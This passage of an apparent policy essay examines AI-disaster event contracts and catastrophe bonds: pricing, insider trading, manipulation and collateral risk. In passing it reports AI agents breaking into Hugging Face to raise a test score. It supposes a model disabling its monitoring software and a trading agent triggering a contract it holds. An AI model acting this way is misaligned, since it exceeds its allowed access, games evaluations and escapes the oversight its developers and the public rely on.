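Exchanges could speed up the test by listing many similar contracts. If they offered C separately for ten regions, ten years would produce 100 results, and if 1% prices were accurate, about one of those results should be an attack. This works only if the results are fairly independent. If all ten regions use the same control software, a single flaw could cause ten blackouts in one night after decades without any, and the 100 results would provide closer to ten results' worth of evidence.

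Another approach is to test traders on smaller and more frequent AI incidents. People who correctly price the chance of a stolen database or a two-hour outage at least understand something about the systems. But the biggest disasters may have different causes, so these traders could still misprice them, just as an insurer with excellent data on kitchen fires could badly misjudge the chance of a fire that destroys a city.

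### Reading news, dates and thresholds

Changes in a price can be more informative than its level. The earlier formula has a simpler form in terms of odds:

*q* / (1 − *q*) = *m* × *p* / (1 − *p*).

If *m* stays the same, the odds implied by the price change by the same proportion as traders' estimate of the true odds. Suppose a developer announces that its model can operate power-grid controls without help, and contract C rises from 4 to 8 cents within an hour. An observer who doesn't know whether *m* is 1 or 5 can still conclude that traders think the odds of an attack have roughly doubled.

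Kalshi's economic markets respond to news in this way. In the summer of 2025, two Fed governors suggested they might support lower rates, and the implied chance of a cut at the July meeting rose to 25%. It dropped below 10% after a strong employment report. Diercks and colleagues also studied several years of inflation reports and found that when inflation came in 0.1 percentage points higher than economists expected, traders raised their forecast of the Fed's rate by 0.03 to 0.04 points on average. Nobody could calculate a similar average for AI announcements unless comparable ones came out regularly.

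Several things could make the jump in contract C's price misleading. The announcement might increase *m*, for instance by convincing investors that an attack would now bring down the whole stock market. Hedgers might rush to buy. If the exchange paid no interest, most of the original 4 cents could have been compensation to sellers for locking up their money. In that case, with a year to run and sellers setting the price, their estimate of the probability would have far more than doubled, from about 0.2% to 4.3%. And in a thin market, one person buying $40 worth of contracts could cause the jump. An observer should check whether offers to buy and sell have both moved, and by how much, before drawing any conclusion from the last trade.

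Contracts with different deadlines can show when traders expect the danger to arrive. If protection until the end of 2027 costs 3 cents and protection until the end of 2028 costs 9 cents, the 6-cent difference is the price of protection against an attack during 2028. If we ignore risk premiums, traders think an attack is about twice as likely in 2028 as before it. But if sellers could earn 4% interest elsewhere and none on the exchange, they would ask 3.8 cents for a one-year contract and 7.5 cents for a two-year contract even on an event they considered impossible. Those prices would seem to show a steady risk of nearly 4% a year.

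Contracts with different thresholds work in much the same way. Contracts on METR reporting a time horizon above 200, 500 and 1,000 hours would show how much probability traders gave to each range, as Kalshi's contracts do for interest rates. A model that passes 1,000 hours has also passed 500, so if the 1,000-hour contract costs more than the 500-hour one, at least one of the prices is out of date.

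### Conditional contracts

Governments would most like to know whether a policy would prevent a disaster, and conditional contracts seem to provide a way to estimate this. For example, an exchange could list a version of C that counts only if the government first halts AI training, as in contract B. If there is no halt, everyone gets their money back. A second version would count only if there is *no* halt. The two prices would estimate the chance of an attack with and without a halt. The economist Robin Hanson has proposed that governments choose policies by comparing prices like these.

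The first contract could trade at 7.3 cents and the second at 3.2 cents even if a halt would cut the danger in half. Those prices would make it look as if a halt would more than double the danger.

Suppose there is a 20% chance that hostile groups already have an AI system that can attack the grid. The intelligence agencies will know whether this is true, but traders won't. The government is much more likely to order a halt if the threat is real.

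| | Threat is real (20%) | No such threat (80%) |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a halt | 50% | 5% |
| Chance of an attack without a halt | 20% | 1% |
| Chance of an attack with a halt | 10% | 0.5% |

A halt halves the risk in both columns, but the government mostly orders one when the threat is real. The chance of a halt is 0.2 × 50% + 0.8 × 5%, or 14%, and the threat is real in 10 of those 14 percentage points. The chance of a halt followed by an attack is 1.02%, so the chance of an attack given a halt is 1.02% ÷ 14%, or 7.3%. The same calculation without a halt gives 3.2%. The traders' prices correctly reflect this correlation, but a president who read it as cause and effect would reject a policy that works.

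The bias can also make a safety law look more effective than it is, because a government might pass the law only when the industry is already careful enough to accept it. Watching the price of contract C on the day a law passes does not avoid this problem, because traders may learn from the decision what officials know.

Conditional prices come closer to measuring a decision's effect when the decision reveals nothing new about the danger. If a regulator had enough staff to inspect only half of the country's power companies for AI vulnerabilities, it could choose them by lottery. Traders would have no reason to think the chosen companies were more at risk than the others, so any difference between the conditional prices for the two groups would reflect what traders expected the inspections to achieve. This method probably could not be used to estimate the effect of a national halt to AI training,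 because a government is unlikely to decide on one by lottery.

Conditional contracts also worsen the problem of locked-up money. In the example, there is an 86% chance that the exchange will cancel every trade in the first contract and return the deposits. Few people would spend weeks studying the effects of a halt for a 14% chance that their trade would count.

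## Whether traders would profit from secrets, manipulation or harm

Event contracts on AI could reward people for trading on secrets, for changing whether a contract pays, or for causing the harm it covers. Trading on secrets has apparently begun. OpenAI has fired an employee over it, and federal prosecutors have charged a Google engineer. Manipulating a contract would earn an AI company almost nothing while the markets are small, though it might tempt an employee. Hardly anyone would attack a power grid for the money these markets offer now, but that could change if they grew large enough for hedgers to use.

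### What insider-trading law forbids

Suppose the monthly contract on AI break-ins had been trading at 30 cents in July 2026. An OpenAI employee who knew that the company's agents had broken into Hugging Face could have bought 10,000 contracts for $3,000 before OpenAI announced the break-in, and made a $7,000 profit.

This would probably have been illegal. David Miller, the CFTC's enforcement director, explained the law in a March 2026 speech, which Selig (2026) attached to his *Opening Statement of U.S. Commodity Futures Trading Commission Chairman Michael S. Selig* for a House hearing. A trader commits fraud by knowingly using important nonpublic information in breach of a duty to its source. Passing the information to a friend who trades on it can also be fraud. A confidentiality agreement with an employer can create the duty, and Miller says trading on knowledge of the expected date of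 a major product release could break the law.

In the stock market, company insiders also owe a duty to the shareholders they trade against. Miller thinks this theory of insider trading is unlikely to apply to derivatives, because hedgers are supposed to trade on what they know. For example, a farm cooperative that sees problems with its harvest is allowed to hedge before anyone else finds out. By the same reasoning, OpenAI itself might have been free to buy the Hugging Face contract before its announcement, unless the exchange's rules forbade it. An outside researcher who noticed the attack and had no duty of confidentiality could probably have traded too.

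| Contract | Who might know first | Could they lawfully trade on it? |
|---|---|---|
| A: METR reports a long time horizon | Staff at METR and the developer | Probably not, if they have promised confidentiality. The developer itself might be able to |
| B: the government halts training | Federal officials | No. The "Eddie Murphy rule", named after the actor's role in *Trading Places*, forbids it |
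| C: an AI-driven attack causes a blackout | The attackers | They would be using their own secret, so prosecutors would have to rely on laws against manipulation and the attack itself |
| D: insured AI losses exceed $10 billion | Insurers | An insurer could probably use its own claims data, but its employees could not use the data for themselves |

### The soldier, the engineer and the OpenAI employee

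The first American criminal case is against Gannon Ken Van Dyke, an Army soldier. According to the Justice Department's *U.S. Soldier Charged With Using Classified Information To Profit*, he helped plan the raid that captured Venezuela's leader, Nicolás Maduro, on January 3, 2026, and had signed agreements not to reveal classified information. Prosecutors say he opened a Polymarket account in late December, staked about $33,034 on contracts such as "Maduro out by January 31, 2026", and made $409,881 in profit. Three days after the raid, he allegedly asked Polymarket to delete the account. Polymarket says it had identified the trader and referred the matter to the Justice Department, according to Axios' *U.S. soldier arrested for allegedly betting on Maduro raid* (2026).

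Van Dyke received more than 13 times his stake because most traders considered the event unlikely. If his contracts had cost 50 cents each, the same stake would have earned him at most $33,034. Contracts on AI disasters would also be cheap, so they would be unusually profitable for anyone with advance knowledge.

Van Dyke has pleaded not guilty. His lawyers say the bets broke no laws, and jury selection took place on December 7, as Fisher (2026) reports in *Opening statements in trial of soldier who allegedly bet*. The commodities charges depend on whether the contracts were swaps, a question the court left for trial, according to Tupikova's *Van Dyke Polymarket Trial Set to Open Over Maduro Capture Bets* (2026). Prosecutors argue that contracts on Maduro's capture "are inherently economic". If they lose this point, prosecuting people who trade on AI secrets could become harder, although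 wire fraud charges do not require a swap.

The Google case is closer to AI. In May 2026 prosecutors charged Michele Spagnuolo, a software engineer, with using confidential company data to make $1.2 million on Polymarket bets that risked about $2.75 million (U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York, *Google Employee Charged With Insider Trading*). The contracts concerned Google's annual list of popular searches (Sidley, *Prediction Market "Insider Trading" Revisited*, 2026). In September Spagnuolo asked the court to dismiss the charges, arguing that he was just gambling.

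Slashdot's *OpenAI Fires an Employee For Prediction Market Insider Trading* quotes a *Wired* report that OpenAI dismissed someone who had "used confidential OpenAI information in connection with external prediction markets". OpenAI did not name the employee or describe the trades. The head of the data firm Unusual Whales told *Wired* that 13 new accounts had bet about $309,000 on the right outcome in the 40 hours before OpenAI launched its web browser. The timing is suspicious, but it doesn't prove that any of the traders worked at OpenAI.

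### Company and exchange rules

OpenAI says its policies forbid employees from using confidential information for personal gain, "including in prediction markets". Some companies go further by listing contracts that staff may not trade, requiring permission before other trades, and watching for unusual trading around their announcements, according to the law firm Katten's *Trading on Tomorrow* (2026). An AI developer could adopt all three measures, but it would struggle to detect an employee who traded through a relative or an anonymous cryptocurrency account.

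Exchanges can punish trades too small to interest prosecutors. Fortune (2026) reported that Kalshi fined a video editor who worked for the YouTube star MrBeast $20,000 and suspended him for two years over about $4,000 of trades, and that his employer then fired him. Miller says the CFTC will not spend its resources on trivial cases. A researcher who made $500 from an early look at a METR result would therefore have more to fear from the exchange and their employer than from the government.

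### Whether informed trading helps everyone else

Some people think insiders should be free to trade because their trades make prices more accurate. Gizmodo's *The Great Insider Trading Reckoning Reportedly Hits OpenAI* says prediction markets have tried to attract people with inside information for this reason. If OpenAI's staff had bought the July contract until its price reached 90 cents, the public could have guessed who was responsible before the company's announcement.

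However, other traders would have paid for that information. Suppose a dealer offers to buy and sell contract C, which has a 5% chance of paying. A share *s* of the dealer's customers know the outcome, and the rest buy or sell at random. The dealer loses to every insider and must recover the money from everyone else. In a standard model that Lawrence Glosten and Paul Milgrom published in 1985, the dealer breaks even by selling at a price *a* that satisfies

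*a* / (1 − *a*) = (0.05 / 0.95) × (1 + *s*) / (1 − *s*).

With no insiders, the dealer charges 5 cents. If a fifth of customers are insiders, the price is 7.3 cents, and if half are, it is 13.6 cents. At that price, a factory that wanted 100,000 contracts would pay $13,600 for protection worth $5,000. Many hedgers would stop buying, and once all the customers without inside information had left, the insiders would have nobody to trade with and the price would no longer reflect what they knew.

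Informed trading is therefore more useful for a contract like A, whose main purpose is to provide information, than for C or D. Even for A, a government could learn what developers had found by requiring them to report it.

An accurate price can also help the wrong people. In the Maduro case, reports of unusual trading appeared only after the raid. Earlier reports could have warned Maduro's guards. A sudden rise in a contract on AI break-ins might also alert criminals to an unfixed security flaw. The current law seems a reasonable compromise, since it lets companies hedge with their own information but stops employees from selling their employers' secrets.

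### Changing whether a contract pays

Someone who controls the event can profit from a contract without knowing a secret in advance. A developer, for example, might hide an incident, delay an announcement past the contract's deadline, or train a model to do well on METR's tasks.

The rewards would be tiny for a large developer. A buyer of every contract in the earlier order book for C would spend $18,800 and gain $181,200 if C paid. Kalshi's contract terms have often limited each member to a $25,000 position, which would allow a purchase of about that size. Anthropic took in $181,200 every three minutes in the first half of 2026. Training a model for METR's tasks could cost far more than $181,200, and a developer that did it would probably want publicity.

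An employee might find the same sum tempting, but concealing an incident pays much less than causing one. If traders think an incident is unlikely, "no" costs about 95 cents, so a $25,000 position would earn only about $1,300. Concealment pays more once rumors spread, because "no" gets cheaper. Between Hugging Face's announcement of the attack and OpenAI's admission, it might have cost 40 cents. An OpenAI manager could then have bought $25,000 worth and made a $37,500 profit by delaying the company's statement until September, after the contract's deadline. But colleagues would have had to stay quiet, and Hugging Face might have identified the attacker itself. The company could also have faced a penalty of up to $1 million if California's SB 53 required it to report the incident.

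Manipulation is most plausible when someone can change the outcome easily and at no loss to themselves. In October 2025 traders had staked about $84,000 on which words Coinbase's executives would say on a call with investors. The chief executive, Brian Armstrong, settled the bets at the end of the call by reading out several of the words, including "Bitcoin" and "Web3", in one sentence. Nobody showed that he had a financial interest in the result. A manager who can release a model on the last day of one month or the first day of the next has similar power over many AI contracts.

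Outsiders can interfere too. Some existing AI contracts are settled using the leaderboard now called LMArena, and in 2025 Yangsibo Huang and colleagues showed in an offline simulation that roughly a thousand votes could change its rankings. LMArena has defenses against this, but a trader could still try. Traders may also pressure whoever reports the result. In March 2026 the Israeli journalist Emanuel Fabian said Polymarket users had threatened to kill him unless he rewrote a story about an Iranian missile, because his report could decide their bets. METR's staff might face similar threats if millions of dollars depended on one of their estimates.

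Exchanges could make AI contracts harder to manipulate by barring the people who control an event from trading on it, and by avoiding short deadlines that a manager could miss on purpose. Changing an outcome to collect the payout could be illegal manipulation even if the trader used no one else's secrets.

### Safety scores and concealment

A catastrophe bond could give a developer a much stronger reason to hide an incident. Under the AI Frontiers proposal, a worse safety score would mean a higher coupon.

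Suppose a model disables its monitoring software during a private test. If reporting this would raise the developer's coupon from 10% to 14%, as in the earlier example, the developer would save $4 million a year on a $100 million bond by not reporting it. On a $5 billion bond, the developer would save $200 million a year, over a thousand times the largest gain from the order book for C. A larger difference between the coupons would give developers a stronger reason both to improve safety and to hide failures.

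The designers could reduce this problem by scoring developers on what outside auditors find and by not penalizing prompt reports of minor failures. They could also add a clause that lets investors recover money if the developer hid an incident, but it would have to protect victims who had already received money.

The bond could also make the developer less careful, which insurers call moral hazard. Suppose an extra security team costs $1 million a year and cuts the annual chance of a $100 million loss from 3% to 1%. Without the bond, the team saves the developer $2 million a year on average, so it is worth hiring. If the bond covers the whole loss and the coupon stays the same, the developer saves nothing by hiring the team. If the developer had to pay the first $60 million itself, the team would save it $1.2 million a year on average and would be worth hiring. A lower coupon for developers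 with such a team could have the same effect, but only if investors could tell whether the team reduced the risk.

### The Pentagon's Policy Analysis Market

The best-known planned market on political violence never opened. In the early 2000s DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, funded development of the Policy Analysis Market, which would have let traders forecast events in the Middle East. Robin Hanson helped design it.

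The market was mainly about broad trends in Egypt, Iran, Iraq, Israel, Jordan, Saudi Arabia, Syria and Turkey. For each country and each quarter, traders would have forecast military activity, political instability, economic growth, and American military and financial involvement. They could also have traded on combinations, such as whether instability in Jordan would rise if American troops left Saudi Arabia. A few measures covered the whole region or the world, including the number of Western casualties from terrorism.

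The project's website also had a sample screen that listed the assassination of the Palestinian leader Yasser Arafat and the overthrow of Jordan's king. On July 28, 2003, four days before traders could register, Senators Ron Wyden and Byron Dorgan denounced the project, which Wyden called "a federal betting parlor on atrocities and terrorism". The senators objected that people could profit from murder and that terrorists might trade. The Pentagon canceled the market the next day, and John Poindexter, who ran the DARPA office responsible, soon resigned.

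The economist Joseph Stiglitz doubted that the first thousand traders would know anything about terrorist plots that the FBI and CIA did not, and warned that manipulation could create a false sense of security or alarm.

Hanson replied that the assassination examples were a minor part of the website and misrepresented the project. The stakes would have been too small to make an attack worthwhile, and a terrorist who traded would have moved the price and given the authorities a clue. In later work, he suggested keeping sensitive prices secret or letting only selected people trade. He also studied the press coverage and, though not a neutral judge, found that better-informed articles tended to be more favorable.

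Hanson was right about the actual design, because winning a few hundred dollars would not make starting a war profitable. His defense would be weaker for a modern exchange that accepted large bets on a single attack. People might also miss the clue in the price, as they apparently did before the Maduro raid.

### When causing harm would pay

Terrorists can already bet on their attacks in the stock market. The 9/11 Commission investigated suspicious trades in airline shares before the attacks and found innocent explanations. In 2017, however, a man bought options that would gain value if shares in the German football club Borussia Dortmund fell, then bombed the team's bus solely to profit from them. He injured a player and a police officer, and a court sentenced him to 14 years in prison. Attacks like this seem to be very rare.

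Contract C would give hackers little reason to attack the grid. In 2015 hackers cut power to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine after months of preparation, and the outage lasted only hours. C requires a much larger and longer blackout, and the attacker would make only $181,200 from the orders on the book. Colonial Pipeline, an American fuel company, paid $4.4 million to ransomware criminals in 2021. A group capable of triggering C could probably make far more by demanding a ransom.

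Smaller harms are a more realistic worry. The monthly contract on AI break-ins would pay even if the agent did no damage. A trader could set up a small company, steer an agent into its computers, and have the company announce that nobody had ordered the attack, all for perhaps a few hundred dollars. The exchange should therefore require serious damage to an established organization and independent confirmation of the cause.

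The incentive would grow if AI made attacks cheaper or if the market became larger. If the market could supply the $300 million of protection a developer might want, an attacker who managed to spend $1 million on contracts at 5 cents each would gain $19 million. Identity checks and limits on how much each trader can buy would help, but a criminal group could spread its purchases across many accounts.

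An AI agent might cause an event without any person intending it. If a trading firm told an agent to make as much money as possible and gave it access to hacking tools, the agent might discover that it could trigger a contract it already held. This is plausible, since OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in pursuit of a test score. A firm could reduce the risk by keeping trading agents away from such tools.

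### Sellers who want to prevent the event

For every dollar an attacker gains, the sellers lose a dollar, so in principle the market rewards prevention as much as harm. A security researcher who found a flaw in the grid's software could buy "no" contracts, report the flaw, and profit when the attack never happened.

However, an attacker can earn far more per dollar invested than a researcher. If "yes" costs 5 cents, an attacker can make a profit of $95,000 on $5,000. A researcher who puts $5,000 into "no" at 95 cents earns about $263. The attacker also needs only one weakness, while the researcher may fix one and still lose the money when someone exploits another. If 200 people sold the contracts, none would have enough at stake to justify paying for a security inspection.

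A few large investors in a catastrophe bond would have a better reason to act than anonymous sellers on an exchange. A fund with $50 million in an AI developer's bond might pay $200,000 for an audit, and could refuse to buy the next bond if the developer ignored the results. The investors could also agree on audits before the sale, which anonymous sellers cannot easily do.

Buyers with too much protection could themselves make a disaster more likely. Suppose a utility expected to lose $30 million in a blackout and had paid $5 million for $100 million of contract C. A blackout would leave it $65 million better off, and it could raise the odds of one just by postponing a security upgrade, without attacking its own grid. No exchange could sell it that much protection today. If one ever can, it should limit utilities' positions to the losses they can document, much as insurance law limits what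 an owner can collect on a house.

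## When the disaster destroys the payer or the value of the payment

The winner of an event contract can go unpaid even if the seller deposited the full amount in advance. Full collateral protects the winner if the seller goes bankrupt, but the deposit is still held in a bank, a Treasury bill or some other asset, and computers have to record who owns it. A worse disaster is more likely to damage these too. Contracts C and D, on a regional blackout and $10 billion of insured losses, would probably pay in all but the most extreme versions of those events. Contract E, on the deaths of a tenth of humanity, probably would not. Traders who doubt they will be paid offer less for a contract, so its price can fall while the danger grows. Governments can cover larger losses than exchanges or insurers, but they also have a limit.

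### A seller that fails in the same disaster

Suppose a lender to data centers wants $100 million of protection against the halt to AI training in contract B. It signs a private swap with a hedge fund that puts up no collateral. The fund has $120 million, normally enough to cover the payment, but all of it is in AI shares. When the government announces the halt, those shares fall by 70%, leaving the fund with $36 million to pay a debt of $100 million.

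Wrong-way risk is the risk that the party who owes you money fails because of the event you insured against. In *Credit Default Swaps Do Not Insure U.S. Debt* (2011), the Center for Economic and Policy Research, a think tank, gave the extreme example of a New York insurer that sells cover against a nuclear strike on New York.

Real sellers have come fairly close to this. During Europe's debt crisis, the French bank BNP Paribas had sold $4 billion of protection on French government debt, 12% of the world total, according to Fortune (2012). Italy's Monte dei Paschi di Siena had sold $3 billion on Italian debt. If Italy had defaulted, the Italian bank would probably have failed too. The fund manager Peter Tchir called this "the ultimate moral-hazard trade". A bank that expects to fail if its government defaults loses nothing more by promising to pay in that event, and it collects premiums until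 then.

Such a seller can undercut everyone else, and the buyer may take the low price to mean that the risk is small. A company whose whole business depends on AI would be in the same position if it sold unsecured protection against an AI disaster.

### The clearing house's order of losses

Full collateral would have protected the lender, but that protection weakens if exchanges start allowing margin on contracts like C, as Kalshi has proposed for some of its markets. A trading firm that sells 100 million of these contracts at 5 cents each would deposit $95 million with full collateral, but might deposit $20 million with margin.

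If the attack happens, the firm owes $95 million (an invented figure). If the firm cannot pay, the clearing house normally draws on other money in a fixed order.

| Source of money | Amount | Still owed |
|---|---|---|
| The firm's margin | $20 million | $75 million |
| The firm's own contribution to a shared guarantee fund | $5 million | $70 million |
| Part of the clearing house's capital | $5 million | $65 million |
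| Other members' contributions to the guarantee fund | $30 million | $35 million |
| Extra payments that the clearing house can demand from surviving members | $15 million | $20 million |

The buyers also have $5 million of their own on deposit. Together they would receive $80 million of the $100 million they had won, or 80 cents per contract. At this point a clearing house can usually cut the winners' gains or cancel contracts.

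One trader's losses can use up much of these reserves. In September 2018, a Norwegian trader's losing positions in electricity consumed about two-thirds of the members' default fund at Nasdaq's Swedish clearing house. In the crash of October 1987, the company that guaranteed Hong Kong's stock-index futures ran out of money, and the government had to organize a rescue.

Margin works better for wheat or oil than for disasters. The price of wheat usually moves a few percent a day, so the clearing house has time to ask for more money. Contract C could jump from 5 cents to nearly $1 in minutes, and the firms that would have to cover the shortfall might also be losing money on their AI shares that day. An exchange that wants hedgers to trust a disaster contract should therefore keep requiring full collateral, even though this makes protection more expensive.

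### What full collateral leaves exposed

Suppose the clearing house for contract C holds the full $100 million in a bank. Federal deposit insurance normally covers only $250,000 per depositor, so if the bank failed, the winners could have to wait for most of the money or lose part of it.

A digital dollar can also lose value if a bank holding its reserves fails. USDC, the digital currency that Polymarket's traders used for years, is worth a dollar because its issuer, Circle, holds a dollar of reserves for each one. When Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023, Circle had $3.3 billion there, and USDC briefly traded below 90 cents. It recovered after the federal government guaranteed the bank's deposits. If contract C had settled while USDC was below 90 cents, a winner who needed cash immediately would have lost more than a tenth of the payout.

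Treasury bills are probably the best collateral for contracts on most AI disasters, because frightened investors usually buy them. But someone still has to process the payments, and in 1979 the Treasury failed to redeem $122 million of bills on time. It blamed a late increase in the debt ceiling, heavy demand from small investors and a failure of word-processing equipment, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Treasury Securities and the U.S. Sovereign Credit Default Swap Market*.

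An AI-run attack could seriously damage the systems that settle trades and payments. In November 2023, ordinary ransomware disabled computers at the American arm of the Chinese bank ICBC, which reportedly had to send details of its Treasury trades by messenger on a USB stick. Newer AI models are much better at breaking into computer systems. Trout and colleagues report that the head of the National Security Agency told senators that Anthropic's Mythos model had got into "almost all of our classified systems" within hours.

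If an attacker altered the clearing house's records, the $100 million might be safe, but nobody could prove who should receive it. Backups in separate places and printed daily statements would help. If the records still conflicted, the winners would have to wait for a court. Exchanges must also have emergency rules that let them suspend trading or close out positions, and a buyer could lose the payout if the exchange used those rules before settlement.

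### Four hurricane and earthquake bonds that failed without a disaster

Catastrophe bond collateral has failed before. When the investment bank Lehman Brothers collapsed in September 2008, Standard & Poor's downgraded four catastrophe bonds. Artemis' *Lehman Brothers related catastrophe bonds on credit watch* lists them as Willow Re ($250 million), Newton Re ($150 million), Ajax Re ($100 million) and one class of Carillon ($84.5 million).

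The vehicles that issued these bonds held securities other than Treasury bills, often backed by loans such as mortgages, and signed a "total return swap" with a Lehman subsidiary. The subsidiary took the securities' uncertain returns and in exchange promised to make steady payments and cover any loss in the securities' value. When the housing market collapsed, the securities lost value, and Lehman was bankrupt and could not cover the loss.

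*A Comprehensive Overview of the Insurance-Linked Securities Market*, a report by the NAIC, the association of US insurance regulators, identifies several design flaws as causes, in addition to Lehman's failure. Nobody had to add collateral when its market value fell. The vehicles had invested too heavily in similar assets, some of which matured after the bonds did. Other assets became almost impossible to sell in the crisis.

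All four bonds eventually defaulted, though no insured disaster had triggered any of them. Carillon, which protected the reinsurer Munich Re against US hurricanes, could not repay its principal in full, as Artemis reported. Newton Re was the last to default, missing an interest payment, according to Insurance Insider ILS's *Final Lehman-struck bond defaults* (2011). The investors bore these losses, but if a hurricane had struck before the bonds matured, the insurers might have received less than the cover they had paid for.

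Later bonds mostly hold money-market funds that buy only Treasury bills, which removes most of the collateral risk for hurricanes. The bank failure during the earlier bonds' term was also bad luck, because hurricanes do not cause mortgage crises. An AI disaster, however, could cause a financial crisis. A vehicle that held data-center loans to earn slightly more interest might lose half its collateral in the same week that the bond triggered.

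### Insurance against a US default

Credit default swaps on the US government, which pay if the Treasury misses a payment, show how traders handle unavoidable wrong-way risk. The Congressional Research Service explains that American banks are poor sellers of these swaps because a serious default would destroy much of their capital.

Buyers have therefore looked abroad. Until 2015, most trades involved American institutions buying from European ones, according to *The Evolving Market for U.S. Sovereign Credit Risk* (2020), a Liberty Street Economics post by two New York Fed economists. The post concludes that the market has little wrong-way risk. The contracts mostly pay in euros (BNN Bloomberg, 2023), which protects the buyer if the dollar falls. An exchange for AI contracts could likewise recruit sellers in several countries and keep some collateral in other currencies.

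These precautions work well against a short delay caused by a fight in Congress. They would do less if the United States could not pay its debts, because banks everywhere hold Treasuries or lend to someone who does. CEPR doubts that any seller would survive to pay.

The swap can pay out a large sum even if the Treasury is only late with a payment. The payout depends on the price of the cheapest eligible Treasury bond. In May 2025 that was a 1.25% bond maturing in 2050, trading at about half its face value. If the Treasury had made one payment a week late, a buyer with $10 million of protection might have received about $5 million. Using this payout, Benzoni and Wernick (2025), in *The 2025 U.S. Debt Limit Through the Lens of Financial Markets*, estimate that swap prices implied a 1.1% chance of default within a year, compared with a peak of 6% in 2011. They warn that the true probability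 is probably lower, because the price includes a risk premium.

This price is a poor measure of the risk that the US government collapses, because nearly all the plausible cases in which a buyer collects are late payments by the government. The contract excludes some of those too. A three-business-day grace period keeps natural disasters, human error and "catastrophic events" from triggering payment, according to the derivatives industry association ISDA (2023). If an AI attack shut down the Treasury's computers for two days, the swaps would pay nothing.

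The market is also tiny. In July 2011 it covered $4.6 billion, while the public held $9.75 trillion of federal debt. Few people seem willing to spend much on insurance that might fail along with what it insures.

### Adding the chance of payment to the price

The earlier formula gave the price of a contract with true probability *p* when a dollar is worth *m* times as much after the disaster. Now let *r* be the chance that a winner actually gets the money. If nobody pays, the buyer loses the purchase price even though the event happened. The most a buyer will offer becomes

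*q* = *r* × *pm* / (*pm* + 1 − *p*).

For a 2% risk with *m* = 3, the price was 5.8 cents. If *r* is 0.3, the price falls to 1.7 cents, which is below the true probability. Someone reading the price cannot tell whether *m* or *r* affects it more.

Three very different situations would produce the same price of 1.7 cents if *m* is 3:

| True probability | Chance of payment |
|---|---|
| 0.58% | 100% |
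| 2% | 30% |
| 20% | 4% |

The price also goes to zero as *m* does. If an event had a 50% chance of happening, and a dollar afterwards would be worth a hundredth of its current value, a buyer would pay about 1 cent even if payment were certain.

A disaster that makes people poorer raises *m*, but *m* collapses once shops are empty or sellers refuse dollars. So the price of protection might rise with the severity of the disaster it covers, peak somewhere around a deep depression, and then fall toward zero.

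The seller's asking price depends on what happens to their deposit when the buyer goes unpaid. If the exchange cancels the contract and refunds both sides, buyer and seller can agree on about 1.8 cents. But if the deposit is lost along with the bank that held it, the seller loses as much as if the buyer had won. The seller still wants 5.8 cents and the buyer offers 1.7, so they don't trade.

A single contract can also cover some disasters after which it would pay and others after which it would not. Suppose that C's 2% risk consists of a 1.8% chance of a limited blackout, after which everyone gets paid, and a 0.2% chance of a national collapse, after which nobody does. With *m* = 3, a buyer would offer 5.2 cents. If the chance of national collapse doubled to 0.4%, the offer would still be 5.2 cents, so a government watching the price would not detect the increase.

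### Whether investors underprice the worst cases

Protection might be too cheap even when the sellers can pay. Coval, Jurek and Stafford (2008), in *Economic Catastrophe Bonds*, argue that this was true of protection on corporate debt before the financial crisis.

Bankers divided a pool of credit default swaps on large, financially sound American companies into slices for investors, as they do with catastrophe bonds. The safest slice would lose money only if many of the companies defaulted, which would happen only in a terrible economy. Credit-rating agencies gave it their top grade, AAA, because such losses were unlikely.

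A rating describes how likely a loss is but not whether it will come in good times or bad. Investors who looked only at the rating would charge the same for covering a loss that comes at random as for covering one that comes only in a depression, when a dollar is worth more.

Coval and colleagues used stock-market options to estimate what investors normally charge for bearing losses in bad times. They found that a buyer of the AAA slice could have earned four to five times the spread by taking similar risks with those options. The gap remained even when they assumed the market could not fall more than 60% over five years.

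Collin-Dufresne, Goldstein and Yang (2012) dispute this in *On the Relative Pricing of Long-Maturity Index Options and Collateralized Debt Obligations*. Coval and colleagues had fitted their model only to the cost of five-year protection on the pool. Collin-Dufresne and colleagues also used the cost of shorter-term protection, which reflects how much investors worry that one company will suddenly fail on its own. If more of the risk comes from isolated failures, less comes from many companies failing together, so protection on the safest slice should cost less. With the shorter-term costs included, they found little mispricing before the crisis. They also found it odd that the hedge funds and investment banks in this market would make such a simple mistake. Seo and Wachter (2016), in *Do Rare Events Explain CDX Tranche Spreads?*, similarly explain the prices with a model in which the chance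 of an economic disaster changes over time.

The critics make a fairly strong case about this market, but the mistake that Coval and colleagues describe would be easier to make with AI bonds. Investors could compare corporate debt with decades of defaults and actively traded options. For an AI bond, they might have only a modeler's estimate of expected loss, and might charge the usual rate for a hurricane bond with the same expected loss. The coupon would then be too low for the harm a loss could do them.

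Collin-Dufresne and colleagues also found that ordinary stock option prices could not determine how likely a catastrophic crash was. Assumptions that produced almost identical option prices gave very different values for the safest slice, because nobody traded options that paid only in such an extreme crash. Active markets in small AI incidents would have the same limitation. Even very accurate prices for two-day outages could leave the chance of a far worse event almost completely uncertain.

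### Where contracts C, D and E would stop paying

The event that triggers C would probably leave the financial system working. In August 2003 a blackout cut power to about 50 million people in the United States and Canada, and the New York Stock Exchange opened the next morning. C requires an outage affecting only a million customers in one region. If the exchange that lists C kept its computers and banks outside that region, *r* should be close to 1. *r* would be much lower if the same attack disabled grids across the country for a month.

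D should also pay at its $10 billion threshold, which is small compared with what natural catastrophes cost insurers each year. But D pays one dollar whether losses reach $10 billion or $1 trillion. At $1 trillion, many of the insurers that bought it would be bankrupt. The payout would go to their creditors and policyholders and cover very little of what they were owed.

E is much less likely to pay, even though nine-tenths of humanity might survive. The Second World War killed roughly 3% of the world's population. The Tokyo Stock Exchange closed in August 1945 and did not reopen until May 1949. By then inflation had destroyed most of the yen's value, so a Japanese investor who had won a fixed sum in yen in 1945 would have collected money worth almost nothing.

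The result would depend on how the deaths happened. If an engineered disease killed 800 million people over five years, mostly in countries far from the exchange, the clearing house might keep operating and E might pay in full. A sudden collapse of power, transport and government would make payment very unlikely. If everyone died, both *r* and *m* would be zero. A seller of a contract that paid only in that case would have no financial reason to refuse any price that covered the interest lost on the deposit, because the seller could not lose while alive.

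### Mutuals and shared liability

Most AI disasters would fall well short of this, and victims would need a payer with more money than the exchanges and bond markets can supply. Private cover could grow a lot. Trout and colleagues think insurers could offer AI policies with limits in the billions by 2030 if they share data and agree on standards, but they consider losses above about $50 billion all but uninsurable in ordinary private markets.

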